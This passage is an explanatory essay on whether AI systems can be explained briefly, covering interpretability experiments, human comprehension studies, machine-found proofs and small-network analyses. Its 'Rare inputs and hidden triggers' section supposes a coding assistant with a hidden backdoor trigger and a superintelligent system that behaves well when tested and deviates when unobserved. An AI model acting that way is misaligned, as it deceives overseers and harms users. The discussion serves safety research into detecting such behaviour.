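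Sutter and colleagues found that such maps can also be trained. They used Pythia, a family of small language models, and a task where the model must work out who received something. After a sentence about Juana and Kristi, the model should complete "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but those with 31 million and 70 million did not. Yet with a complicated enough map, a simple algorithm for the task perfectly fitted untrained models of every size, whose weights were still random. A linear map came close to a perfect fit only when the 410-million-parameter model was fully trained, and the map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's.

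The description length of the explanation includes both the algorithm and the map, so a short algorithm with an enormous map is a long explanation. For the small network with the four items, whose layers have 16 units, a linear map takes at most 256 numbers, while a lookup table has to grow with the number of inputs.

Counting the bits doesn't determine how complicated a map can be before it performs the computation itself instead of describing the network's. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to set that limit, and they note that researchers argued for years about a similar problem with simpler methods without resolving it. Testing the map on new material is a useful check. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on sentences with names absent from its training data, its accuracy was low, which suggests that it had learned the names and not a general mechanism.

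### Coarse-grained automata

Cellular automata, the rows of cells that Finzi and colleagues used in their experiments, give a cleaner test of whether abstractions exist, because the map from cells to coarse values can be simple and the agreement exact. Some automata appear to be computationally irreducible, which means that predicting their state after a million steps can't take much less work than running all million steps. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for coarser descriptions of the 256 simplest rules. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, assigned each block a single coarse value, and searched for a new rule that predicts the coarse values exactly, from every possible starting row, without using the original cells.

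Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. A cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours were 001, 100 or 111, and otherwise becomes 0. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row into blocks of three and gave a block the coarse value 1 only if all three cells were 1. The coarse values then follow rule 128, under which a cell becomes 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1.

We can check this by hand. In rule 146, three 1s in a row can only come from five 1s in a row one step earlier, which can only come from seven, and so on. A run of 1s therefore loses one cell at each end with every step. Without simulating the random-looking pattern around it, we can predict that a run of 301 will be down to a single 1 after 150 steps, whatever the rest of the row contains.

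Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarser description for 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their symmetrical versions, such as mirror images. They didn't know whether these rules have no coarser description or whether finding one needed more computing power, but they suspected the latter. Rule 30 is also the rule on which Finzi and colleagues' language models made no progress.

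The figure of 240 is less impressive than it sounds, because some of the descriptions contain almost no information. An abstraction is useful only if people can use it to answer a question they have. Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can, so no method can answer every question about its long-term behaviour. Israeli and Goldenfeld did find a predictable coarse version of it, but they call the result trivial. This version only records whether a block is 01010, a pattern that rule 110 never produces and that can therefore occur only in the starting row.

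Still, coarse descriptions were far more common than they would be by chance. With blocks of two cells, about a third of the 256 rules had a coarse version that used only 0s and 1s. A block of two cells has four possible states, so Israeli and Goldenfeld also tried random rules for cells with four states, and only about one in 16 million had such a version. The rates differ because the rules for blocks follow from the short rule that governs the cells, while random rules have no such structure, like the coin-toss bank. *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, a shorter report by Israeli and Goldenfeld, limits its conclusion to systems whose complexity results from very simple rules. It is unclear how far that includes a language model, since its training procedure is simple but its training data is not.

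### Natural abstractions

Israeli and Goldenfeld often found several valid coarse descriptions of the same automaton. The automaton determines which descriptions work, and people choose among them according to what interests them. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed that people have less choice than this. According to his natural abstraction hypothesis, most of the detail in any part of the world has no effect far away, and the rest can be summarised briefly, as a gas can be by its temperature and pressure. He thinks that human concepts mostly correspond to such summaries, and that many kinds of mind, including AI systems, will arrive at roughly the same ones. If he is right, people could explain even a superintelligent system largely in terms they already have.

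There are several reasons for doubt. Fleisher expects the features that networks track to look arbitrary to people. A system with more computing power may also benefit from finer distinctions than people can handle. Weather forecasters with faster computers divide the atmosphere into smaller cells because this improves their forecasts. And shared concepts don't guarantee short explanations. AlphaZero and a human player both work with bishops and pawns, but the full reason for one of AlphaZero's moves may still involve thousands of positions. Even if the hypothesis is true, it concerns how a system represents the world, and people may be more worried about what the system will do.

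### Rare inputs and hidden triggers

Suppose researchers have an explanation of how a coding assistant writes secure programs. They have traced the process and confirmed their account with interventions, and it is right about 99.9% of requests. But if a request contains a certain string of 16 letters, the assistant inserts a flaw that lets an intruder in. The explanation leaves out this hidden trigger, which is what its readers most needed to know about.

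An explanation can be long and have a low average error but still miss the trigger. Specifying 16 random letters takes only about 75 bits, so an explanation could leave them out and still account for almost all of a system's complexity. Testing is unlikely to find the trigger either, since trying a million random strings a second for a century would give about a 1 in 14 million chance of hitting it. Intervening on the network has the same weakness, because researchers do it on a sample of inputs that almost certainly won't include the trigger.

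The comparison with physics doesn't help here, because the ideal gas model fails under conditions that physicists can check, and a gas doesn't behave differently when nobody is measuring it. A superintelligent system that aimed to deceive people might recognise when it was being tested, behave exactly as their explanation predicted, and depart from it only when it expected not to be caught. The remaining 0.1% of inputs would then be the ones on which a mistaken explanation did the most damage, rather than a random selection. If that damage was irreversible, people would have no chance to correct the explanation afterwards.

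This objection is strong against using an incomplete explanation to prove that a system is safe, but much weaker against using one to discover that a system is dangerous. Researchers can show that the assistant has a trigger by finding the string, or the part of the network that responds to it, and demonstrating the effect, even if they don't understand the rest of the network. To show that it has no trigger, they have to rule out every part of the network and every input that could produce the flaw, so their explanation has to be nearly complete.

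The same asymmetry applies to the bank that approves everyone except people whose answers solve a logic puzzle. One refused application proves that the bank refuses some people, but proving that it refuses no one may take an impractical amount of computing.

However, near-complete coverage doesn't require a completely faithful explanation. In the mortgage example, a bound on the combined effect of 98 features was enough to guarantee the applicant's approval, without any account of what each feature does. Sometimes people can rule out a harm without looking inside the system. If they run the assistant's programs only after a separate, sound checker has proved them free of a certain kind of flaw, no trigger can cause a program with that flaw to be run. But much of what people want from AI systems, such as advice, has no equivalent check, and bounds on what happens inside a deep network are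 hard to obtain.

Auditors can therefore find a hidden goal in a real model while most of the model remains unexplained. How reassuring it is to find nothing depends on how much of the model their methods could have covered.

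## Experiments on what people can follow

Suzuki and Wang estimate that a person who reads without a pause takes in about 4 billion bits a year and would need fourteen years to read the weights of a model with 7 billion parameters. This overstates how much information the reader takes in, because it counts 7 bits per character. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that English is so predictable that a letter carries only about one bit of information. At that rate, a year of non-stop reading supplies about 600 million bits.

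Readers also forget most of what they read. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated from memory experiments that people retain about two bits per second of study, whether they study text, pictures or something else. Over a lifetime, that adds up to roughly a billion bits. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, a network with fewer than 300 million parameters could hold as much.

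Fourteen people could read the weights of the 7-billion-parameter model in a year if they divided the file between them. But each person would know only their own share, and the model's behaviour depends on all the weights in combination.

### A few things at a time

Following an explanation also requires working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about at the moment. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller argued that it holds about seven items. What counts as an item depends on what the person already knows. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of CIAFBINSA, a string of nine letters that is only three items to someone who recognises the CIA, FBI and NSA.

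Miller also described a man who had trained himself to convert each group of five binary digits into a number from 0 to 31. He could listen to 40 random zeros and ones and repeat them without a mistake, while most people manage about nine. He remembered them as eight familiar numbers, which together contain the same information as the 40 digits. Working memory therefore has no fixed capacity in bits, and Rao's k, a single figure for the highest complexity a person can handle, doesn't account for how much practice can change that limit.

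In 2001, Nelson Cowan lowered Miller's estimate to about four items, relying on experiments that prevent people from grouping the material or repeating it to themselves. In one such experiment, by Steven Luck and Edward Vogel, coloured squares appeared for a tenth of a second, vanished for nearly a second and then reappeared, sometimes with one colour changed. People almost always noticed the change with up to three squares, but missed it increasingly often from four upwards.

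Remembering colours is easier than working out how several things affect one another. In 2005, Graeme Halford and colleagues tested how many interacting variables people can follow, using 30 academics and graduate students who were used to interpreting data. Variables interact when the effect of one depends on others. In an interaction of three variables, for example, people may prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, the preference may be stronger for chocolate cakes, and the difference that chocolate makes may depend on whether the cake is iced. The participants had to match descriptions like this to bar charts. Their speed and accuracy fell sharply between three variables and four, and with five they did no better than guessing.

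Halford and colleagues deliberately chose problems that are hard to break into parts, but many explanations are easier to divide. The bank's even-number rule is an interaction of 100 variables, yet a clerk can apply it by going down the form and tracking whether the count so far is even or odd. A limit of about four variables applies to each step of an explanation, not to the whole.

This suggests a better argument than Yampolskiy's comparison between a memory of seven items and one of a trillion. A superintelligent system might rely on concepts that combine twenty variables at once and can't be broken into smaller concepts that mean anything to people. Computer chips divide every computation into steps with two or three inputs, and a person could follow any one step. But there may be trillions of steps, and someone who had checked a thousand might have no idea what they were for.

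### Formula length and difficulty

Step 3 of the argument depends on a link between Kolmogorov complexity and how hard something is to understand. The best direct evidence for this link is a series of experiments that the psychologist Jacob Feldman published in 2000.

Feldman used objects with three or four features, each with two possible values. A concept was a rule that picked out some of the objects. Participants were shown the objects for a limited time, already sorted into those that fitted the concept and those that didn't, and then had to classify them one by one. Feldman tested 41 types of concept, more than anybody before him. Each concept can be written as a formula that combines features using only "and", "or" and "not", and the formula's length is the number of times features appear in it. He found that people made more mistakes on concepts whose shortest formula was longer.

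The table shows how this measure works for a bank that asks three yes-or-no questions, a, b and c, and approves four of the eight possible forms.

| The bank approves a form if | Shortest formula | Length |
|---|---|---|
| the answer to a is yes | a | 1 |
| a and b have the same answer | (a and b) or (not a and not b) | 4 |
| a is yes and so is b, or a is no and c is yes | (a and b) or (not a and c) | 4 |
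| at least two answers are yes | (a and b) or (c and (a or b)) | 5 |
| the number of yeses is even | (a and ((b and not c) or (not b and c))) or (not a and ((b and c) or (not b and not c))) | 10 |

Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins had tested rules of these kinds in 1961. People found the first easiest to learn and the last hardest, as the lengths predict. But they learned the second more easily than the third, although the two formulas are equally long. (Later experimenters haven't always found this difference.) Feldman's figures agreed better with the 1961 results because he had given the third and fourth rules a length of 6, but Ronaldo Vigo showed in 2006 that Feldman's method of shortening formulas had missed shorter ones. In 2011 Geoffrey Goodwin and Philip Johnson-Laird argued that the number of separate possibilities a person has to keep in mind predicts difficulty better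 than the length of the formula.

The even-number rule shows how much the length of a description depends on the language. For 100 questions, its shortest formula mentions the questions at least 10,000 times, by a theorem that Valeriy Khrapchenko proved in 1971, but somebody who can count can state the rule in one sentence. In 2016, Steven Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman tested how well many possible sets of basic operations predicted the way people learned more than 100 concepts. Some sets predicted the results much better than others, so researchers can use such experiments to investigate which operations people find basic.

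Kolmogorov complexity itself couldn't have predicted Feldman's results. Four features give 16 possible objects, so a list of 16 yes-or-no answers specifies any of his concepts, but the choice of programming language alone can change K by much more than 16 bits. His experiments support the narrower claim that the length of a description in terms people find natural predicts how hard a small concept is to learn. The experiments also measured how well people found a rule from examples, and many who would struggle to discover the even-number rule would understand it at once if somebody told them.

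### Longer rules and clearer models

Lage and colleagues studied people who had the explanation in front of them. They asked about the food preferences and medical symptoms of invented aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Each explanation was a short list of rules. For example, an alien wants dairy or vegetables if it is calm, or if it is grumpy and the weather is rainy. Participants had to work out what the system would recommend, check a recommendation, or decide whether a recommendation would still be right if one fact changed. The researchers recruited 900 people online and analysed results from the 367 who passed the practice questions and didn't take too long over an answer.

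Each extra line in the list added about a second to the time people took to answer correctly, although this effect was statistically clear in only one of the two settings. Each newly defined concept added about six seconds. Mentioning the same condition in more lines made little difference. None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy, perhaps because Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy first, so extra difficulty made them slower instead. Accuracy depended more on the type of question. People made the most mistakes when they had to decide whether changing one fact would change the outcome, which is what an applicant wants to know when she asks how she could have got the loan.

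Mathematicians and programmers shorten their work by naming a concept once and then using the name. Surprisingly, people in these experiments took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the rules used named concepts than when they spelled the concept out each time. But the aliens' concepts were new and participants saw each one only briefly, whereas the man who memorised binary digits had practised his code until it was automatic. A new vocabulary may make a long explanation manageable for someone who spends months learning it, but still hinder someone who needs an answer today.

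No explanation in that study had more than ten lines of rules, apart from the definitions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) also used small models, but its results were less encouraging. The researchers asked 1,250 people to estimate the prices of apartments in New York. One group had no model to help them. The others had a model that was a weighted sum of either two or eight features, in which each bathroom, for instance, added $350,000. Half of those with a model saw the weights, and the other half saw only the predictions, which were the same in every version. After ten practice apartments, participants with a model guessed what it would predict for a new apartment, saw the prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

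People were best at guessing a model's predictions when they saw the weights of the two-feature model. They were worst when they saw the weights of the eight-feature model, doing even worse than people who saw no weights. Yet the eight weights and a starting value are a completely faithful explanation of the model, short enough to fit in a text message.

Seeing how the model worked didn't help people catch its errors either. The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it counted bathrooms without comparing them with bedrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this less than people who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues got the same result with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high. In a later experiment, they added a note pointing out apartments with an odd layout, and the disadvantage of seeing the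 weights nearly disappeared. It also shrank when people estimated the price before they saw the model. The weights seem to have distracted people from the apartment itself.

Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answers, whether right or wrong. The system judged reviews and answered questions from a law-school admission test.

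These results count against the assumption that a short and accurate explanation is enough. But the participants were members of the public with a few minutes for the task. An analyst with a spreadsheet could predict the eight-feature model's output exactly, and could find its mistake about bathrooms by entering a few unusual apartments. The experiments measured what one person can do quickly and unaided, which matters for a customer or a busy doctor, but they are a poor guide to what a team of engineers could learn in a year.

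### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

AlphaZero can be described briefly, but the description reveals nothing of its strategy. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract some of that strategy and teach it to expert chess players.

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers took the continuation it preferred and some that it rejected, then looked for a combination of the network's internal values that was consistently higher along the preferred one. Each such combination was a candidate concept. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, the 2025 journal version, compares the search to looking for a needle in a haystack because there are so many possible combinations.

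The researchers used two filters to remove most of the candidate concepts. To find concepts that could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept and checked whether it then chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. To find concepts that were new to people, they kept those that patterns from AlphaZero's own games captured better than patterns from human games.

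Four top grandmasters then took a three-phase test. They first attempted puzzles based on the concepts, then studied those positions with the moves AlphaZero would have played, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before studying AlphaZero's moves and 24 of 52 (46%) afterward.

If the puzzles were independent trials, a difference that large would arise by chance about once in 25 experiments. The more serious weakness is that Schut and colleagues describe no control group. Some of the improvement may have come from warming up, easier puzzles in the last phase, or a general feel for how AlphaZero plays. The researchers could have distinguished this last explanation from the one they favour by having other grandmasters study AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions and then try the same final puzzles.

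If the effect is real, one encouraging result is that the grandmasters learned the concepts from a few examples, without being told what they were. A concept in the network is a long list of numbers that would have meant nothing to them. The examples were enough because the grandmasters already knew so much chess and, in terms of conditional complexity, a lesson only has to supply the information its reader lacks.

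The filters limit how far this result generalises, however. They kept only concepts that a weaker network could learn from examples, so the experiment could not have found one too complicated to teach. It shows that human experts could learn some of what AlphaZero knew, but not how much more there is. The grandmasters also did not learn to predict AlphaZero in general, and they still missed more than half the puzzles after the lesson.

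Go provides evidence on a larger scale. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a modern Go program to rate 5.8 million moves professionals had played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play had changed little for decades, then rose soon after AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaZero, beat a leading professional in 2016. Players also began to choose moves nobody had played before. The study was observational, so the improvement may have other causes, and players may have memorised some good moves without knowing why they are good. Still, thousands of hours with a stronger system do seem to have taught players something that centuries of human play had not.

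### Proofs that nobody can read

People have argued for half a century about whether they understand a mathematical proof that is too long to read. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. If any map needed a fifth colour, there would be a smallest such map. Appel and Haken listed nearly 1,500 arrangements of regions and showed that this map would have to contain at least one of them. For each arrangement, a computer showed that a map containing it can be coloured with four colours as long as all smaller maps can. Four colours would therefore be enough for the smallest map that needs a fifth, which is a contradiction, so no such map exists.

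The plan of the four colour proof fits in a paragraph, but checking the individual cases took more than a thousand hours of computer time. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that nobody could survey the whole proof, and that accepting it meant relying on something more like an experiment. In 2005 Georges Gonthier answered most of the doubts about its correctness with a version written for Coq, a proof assistant. Such a program accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, and the part people have to trust is small enough for them to inspect. Gonthier's version did little to help mathematicians who wanted to know why four colours are enough. William Thurston, a Fields medallist, thought the controversy had always been about this wish to understand, and had little to do with whether the theorem was true.

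Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek produced a far longer proof in 2016. They asked whether one can colour the whole numbers from 1 to n red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. It is possible up to 7,824 and impossible from 7,825 onwards. Anyone can confirm the first half by checking a colouring. The proof of the second half takes up 200 terabytes and would take 400,000 years to read at Suzuki and Wang's reading speed. A program has checked it, but nobody knows a reason for the number 7,825 that doesn't go through the cases.

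This proof is simple by the measure in the four-step argument, Kolmogorov complexity. A few lines of code could try every colouring of the first 7,825 numbers, although no computer could finish running them, and the software that found the proof is a tiny fraction of the proof's length. The proof is long because it records the work of checking a great many cases, as does the table of best moves in chess endgames.

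Some statements have no short proof from a given set of axioms. Kurt Gödel's methods make it possible to write a statement in arithmetic that amounts to "this statement has no proof with fewer than 10^100 symbols". If it had such a proof, arithmetic would have proved something false. So if arithmetic proves no falsehoods, the statement is true. It can also be proved within arithmetic by checking every text with fewer than 10^100 symbols and confirming that none of them proves it, but that proof is too long to exist in the physical universe. The first argument takes only a few sentences because it assumes that arithmetic proves no falsehoods, which the axioms of arithmetic can't establish. A statement whose proofs are all hopelessly long in one system may therefore have a short explanation in another.

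A group of people can also manage a proof that is too long for any of its members. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic components of all finite symmetries. Its proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, in hundreds of articles by about a hundred mathematicians. Hardly anybody has read it all. Specialists can work with it because each article ends in a theorem that others can use without knowing how to prove it. The fourteen people who divided a model's weights between them would have no such theorems, since no part of the file comes with a statement of what it contributes. Relying on a group also has risks. One part of the classification remained unfinished for about twenty years after its leaders announced success, and two mathematicians then needed more than a thousand pages to complete it.

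### The manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they belong to 372 families of related results and came from an attempt at roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took about three hours of computing on the scale of ChatGPT Pro. If most of the manuscripts are correct, mathematicians will have received a large body of work that no person devised and that no one had understood when it was released.

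Software can do part of the checking. OpenAI supplied many of the proofs in Lean, another proof assistant. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports 300 results in this form. People have to check the others. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one of them and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The three had no Lean proofs, thezvi (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI*.

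Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but mathematicians still have to check that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. Learning something from the proof is even harder. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) describes how a senior colleague of its author looked up one of his favourite problems and tried to read the solution. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Tom's Hardware reports that other researchers came across explanations and formulas that made no sense, and some fear that mathematicians can't build on results if they don't know how the model arrived at them.

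These complaints are weak evidence that the mathematics is beyond people. They date from the first days after the release, and experts can take months or years to work through a difficult proof, even one written by a person. An unreadable manuscript may also just be badly written. OpenAI had a person edit the paper on the Riemann zeta function, one of the most important in the collection, to make it easier to read. If poor writing is the main problem, similar editing should make many of the other manuscripts clear, and another AI system could do much of it. But editing would not shorten a proof that really consists of thousands of unrelated cases.

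Many mathematicians care about the difference between verifying a proof and understanding it because they regard understanding as the purpose of their work. More than two dozen Fields medallists warned in an open letter that the AI industry's rush to solve problems threatened that purpose, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. A company that only wants to know whether a bridge design or an encryption scheme is sound could settle for a proof checked by Lean.

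A reader could also follow every line of the manuscripts without understanding the model that wrote them, including why it chose a particular approach to a proof or how it would respond to another request. OpenAI has published abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the 372 families. It has also said it will pay for workshops and conferences where mathematicians can study the major results.

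## Small networks taken apart

Researchers can try to write out a complete explanation of a small network and count how many bits it takes to account for nearly everything the network does. Nobody can yet do this for a large language model.

### Addition on a dial

The best-known attempt to take apart a small network is *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). It studied a one-layer transformer with roughly 225,000 weights, trained on 30% of the possible sums in wrap-around addition. The sums wrap around at 113, as in DeMoss and colleagues' later experiments, and the network grokked, as theirs did. The researchers already knew the rule for addition but not how the network carried it out, and they found that it used trigonometry.

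Picture a dial whose pointer makes 14/113 of a full turn for every unit. After 113 units the pointer has made exactly 14 turns and is back where it started, so the wrap-around takes care of itself. To add 100 and 50, which should give 37, the network does the following:

1. It converts each number to a position on the dial. For 100, the pointer makes 12 full turns and 44/113 of another. For 50, it makes 6 turns and 22/113 of another.
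2. It works out the position of the sum, 66/113. The network stores positions as sines and cosines, so this step uses identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. It compares this position with that of every possible answer, and scores each answer by the cosine of the angle between the two. The pointer for 37 also stops at 66/113, so the angle is zero and 37 gets the highest possible score, 1.
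4. It does the same on four more dials, which make 35, 41, 42 and 52 turns for every 113 units, and adds up the scores.

A single dial isn't enough, because some wrong answers land very close to the right one on it. The table shows the scores of a few possible answers. For simplicity, it weights the five dials equally, although the network doesn't.

| Answer | Score on the 14-turn dial | Total on all five dials |
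|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1.000 | 5.0 |
| 38 | 0.712 | −2.0 |
| 45 | 0.998 | 1.4 |
| 53 | 0.994 | 2.6 |

No wrong answer scores higher than 53 (21 ties with it), so 37 wins comfortably.

Nanda and colleagues found the sines and cosines in the weights, then intervened to check that the network depended on them. Of the network's 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single dial. Replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the log loss by only 3% and caused no extra mistakes. Removing any one of the five dials from the output made the loss much worse, while removing everything except the five dials cut the loss by 70%. Blocking the ten directions that carry the dials' sines and cosines to the output made the network do worse than random guessing.

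The explanation is short but approximate. The formula takes a few lines, and picking five of the 56 possible dials takes only 22 bits. The explanation accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores, so it fails Suzuki and Wang's test, which requires exact probabilities. The missing 5% seems to matter little, since the network gave better answers without it.

The explanation also has a gap in the middle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues showed what the layer of neurons produces but not how its weights produce it. Later researchers filled this gap for some similar networks by listing the layer's output for every input. Such a list is as long as the behaviour it describes, so it does not compress that behaviour.

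An explanation of one network does not always fit another that does the same job. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that changing the training settings can produce a different mechanism, and that some networks use all the available frequencies while others use only a few. It proposes a more abstract algorithm that covers these cases. A less detailed explanation may therefore hold for more networks.

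### From explanation to proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed judging a short but incomplete explanation by what it helps people prove. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average the networks were right 99.92% of the time.

The network gives each number in the list a weight that grows steeply with the number's size, and copies the number with the most weight to the output. Adding 1 to a number multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so a 50 gets roughly 40 times as much weight as a 47.

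A proof in this setting consists of a calculation that takes the network's weights and returns a percentage, and a mathematical argument that this percentage can never exceed the network's true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. They want a short proof with a guarantee close to the true accuracy. Proving that a network is right at least 0% of the time takes no calculation, but the guarantee is uninformative. Running the network on all 16.8 million possible lists gives its exact accuracy, but the proof is very long.

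| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every list | 2^47 (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Try only lists with at most three different numbers | 2^25 (34 million) | 95.31% |
| Also use the way weight grows with size | 2^21 (2 million) | 70.2% |

The second proof uses the fact that the network's output is a weighted mix of contributions from the numbers in the list. For example, the network must be right about the list 20, 50, 30, 10 if it is right about all the simpler lists that still end in 10 and have 50 as their maximum, but contain only one of 20 and 30. Checking only the simpler lists reduces the computing by a factor of four million and lowers the proven accuracy by less than five percentage points.

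The third proof makes fuller use of the mechanism but guarantees far less, even though the networks are as accurate as before. The proof has to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out does as much harm as possible. A careless proof might even assume that the largest number is 12 when bounding one part of the calculation and 50 when bounding another. Gross and colleagues found a way to avoid much of this loss, and without it the guarantee is only 34.9%. Some other proofs of about the same length guaranteed almost nothing.

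Small errors without any pattern are the hardest to deal with. The weight that numbers receive comes from multiplying four matrices, each of which is close to a simple pattern plus noise. The noise mostly cancels, but proving this requires multiplying out the matrices, which is the work the explanation was supposed to save. Suppose a total has 100 terms, each off by 1 in either direction. If the errors are unrelated, the total is typically off by about 10, but a proof has to allow for 100. If three layers each widen this gap tenfold, the worst-case error is a thousand times the typical one. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why the noise in a network doesn't build up.

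They also counted how many numbers someone would still have to fill in to fix a network's behaviour, given the structure that a proof assumes. The proof that tries every list assumes no structure and leaves about a billion numbers, one for each possible answer to each list. The third proof leaves around 8,000, but the layer sizes imply that the network has only 8,320 weights. Understanding the mechanism therefore gave a description far shorter than a table of the network's behaviour, but hardly shorter than the list of its weights.

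*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a philosophical assessment of interpretability methods, notes that this approach can grade explanations regardless of how researchers found them, and that it rewards both accuracy and simplicity. The networks in the original study had no layers of ordinary neurons. *Modular addition without black-boxes* examines such a layer in addition networks and interprets it as numerical integration, which approximates the area under a curve by adding up the areas of narrow strips.

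### Counting surprises

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, concluded from it that proofs will never work for large networks because they have to allow for every possible interaction among the parts (*Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, June 2024). ARC prefers to assume that there is no hidden pattern until someone points one out, as mathematicians do with the digits of pi. Nobody has proved that a tenth of those digits are zeros, but that is the sensible estimate unless somebody finds a pattern.

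To grade such explanations, ARC adds up two quantities, both in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

Its example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The circuit has two halves, which receive the same inputs and feed into one final gate. The question is why the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

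| What someone has noticed | Explanation | Remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 bit | 106.25 bits | 107.25 bits |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 bits | 91.17 bits | 107.17 bits |
| Every AND in one half is an OR in the other | 23 bits | 0 bits | 23 bits |

Without an explanation, the 256 outputs are like 256 coin tosses that all came up heads. Once someone notices that the final gate is an OR, which gives TRUE for three of its four possible inputs, each TRUE takes only log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits, to describe. The NOT gates hardly help by themselves, but together with the swapped ANDs and ORs they imply that one half of the circuit always gives the opposite of the other. The final gate therefore computes "X or not X", which is always true. The 23 bits come from 23 matches, each of which had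 a one-in-two chance of occurring in a random circuit.

The sum resembles a two-part code, with a pattern and a residue, but it measures how long it takes to explain why this particular arrangement of gates behaves as it does. That explanation takes 23 bits, although the behaviour itself can be described in two words, "always TRUE".

Under ARC's accounting, we can stop looking for a better explanation when the total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that went into producing the behaviour, because there is then no reason to expect one. For a network that has memorised arbitrary facts, a plain list may be the best explanation available. But the bit counts depend on what the alternatives are assumed to be. An OR gate counts as 1 bit only if AND and OR were equally likely to begin with, and the alternatives are much less obvious for a trained network.

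### A network of 432 weights

In January 2026, ARC published *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, as a challenge to other researchers. ARC has spent the most time on the networks that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

| Weights | Length of list | Accuracy | Explained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | wrong about once in 13,000 lists | yes |
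| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | more or less |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | no |

ARC counts a network as explained if someone can calculate its accuracy from the weights, without running it on examples, and the total surprise is low enough. For the network with ten weights, the possible pairs of numbers fall into six regions. In each region the output is a weighted difference of the two numbers, so one can check which number is weighted more heavily there. The checks take about 40 bits, compared with 320 for the weights at 32 bits each. But the number of regions grows exponentially as lists get longer, so the same method would soon need more bits than the weights.

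For the network with 432 weights, ARC's researchers worked out what some of the 16 neurons do. One holds approximately the largest number so far, not counting the latest. Others hold the largest number so far with some other position left out. Using this idea, the researchers built a network by hand that has more neurons and is 99% accurate, better than the trained one. Although they understood the task well enough to do this, they still couldn't account for most of the trained network's neurons, whose connections are denser, or say how the errors in their approximations add up.

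Readers of the post have made some progress in explaining the network. The reply *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)* gives a formula that fits four neurons almost perfectly, but its author calls it far from a complete explanation. Another reader reports that removing almost any part of the network badly hurts its accuracy, so little of it can be ignored as noise.

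At 32 bits each, the 432 weights come to less than 14,000 bits, about a page of text. A person could read them in two minutes and memorise them in a few weeks. By the standard of the four-step argument, this network is trivially simple, yet experts have failed to understand it. Description length can't be the obstacle, which is further evidence that Kolmogorov complexity is a poor measure of how hard a system is to understand.

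ARC's standard is unusually strict. An explanation has to be very precise to beat ordinary testing, because 10,000 random lists are enough to estimate this network's accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. Someone might understand a network quite well and still be unable to match that precision. ARC is this strict because it wants to estimate the probability of rare failures, such as the hidden trigger in the coding assistant, that no realistic number of tests would reveal.

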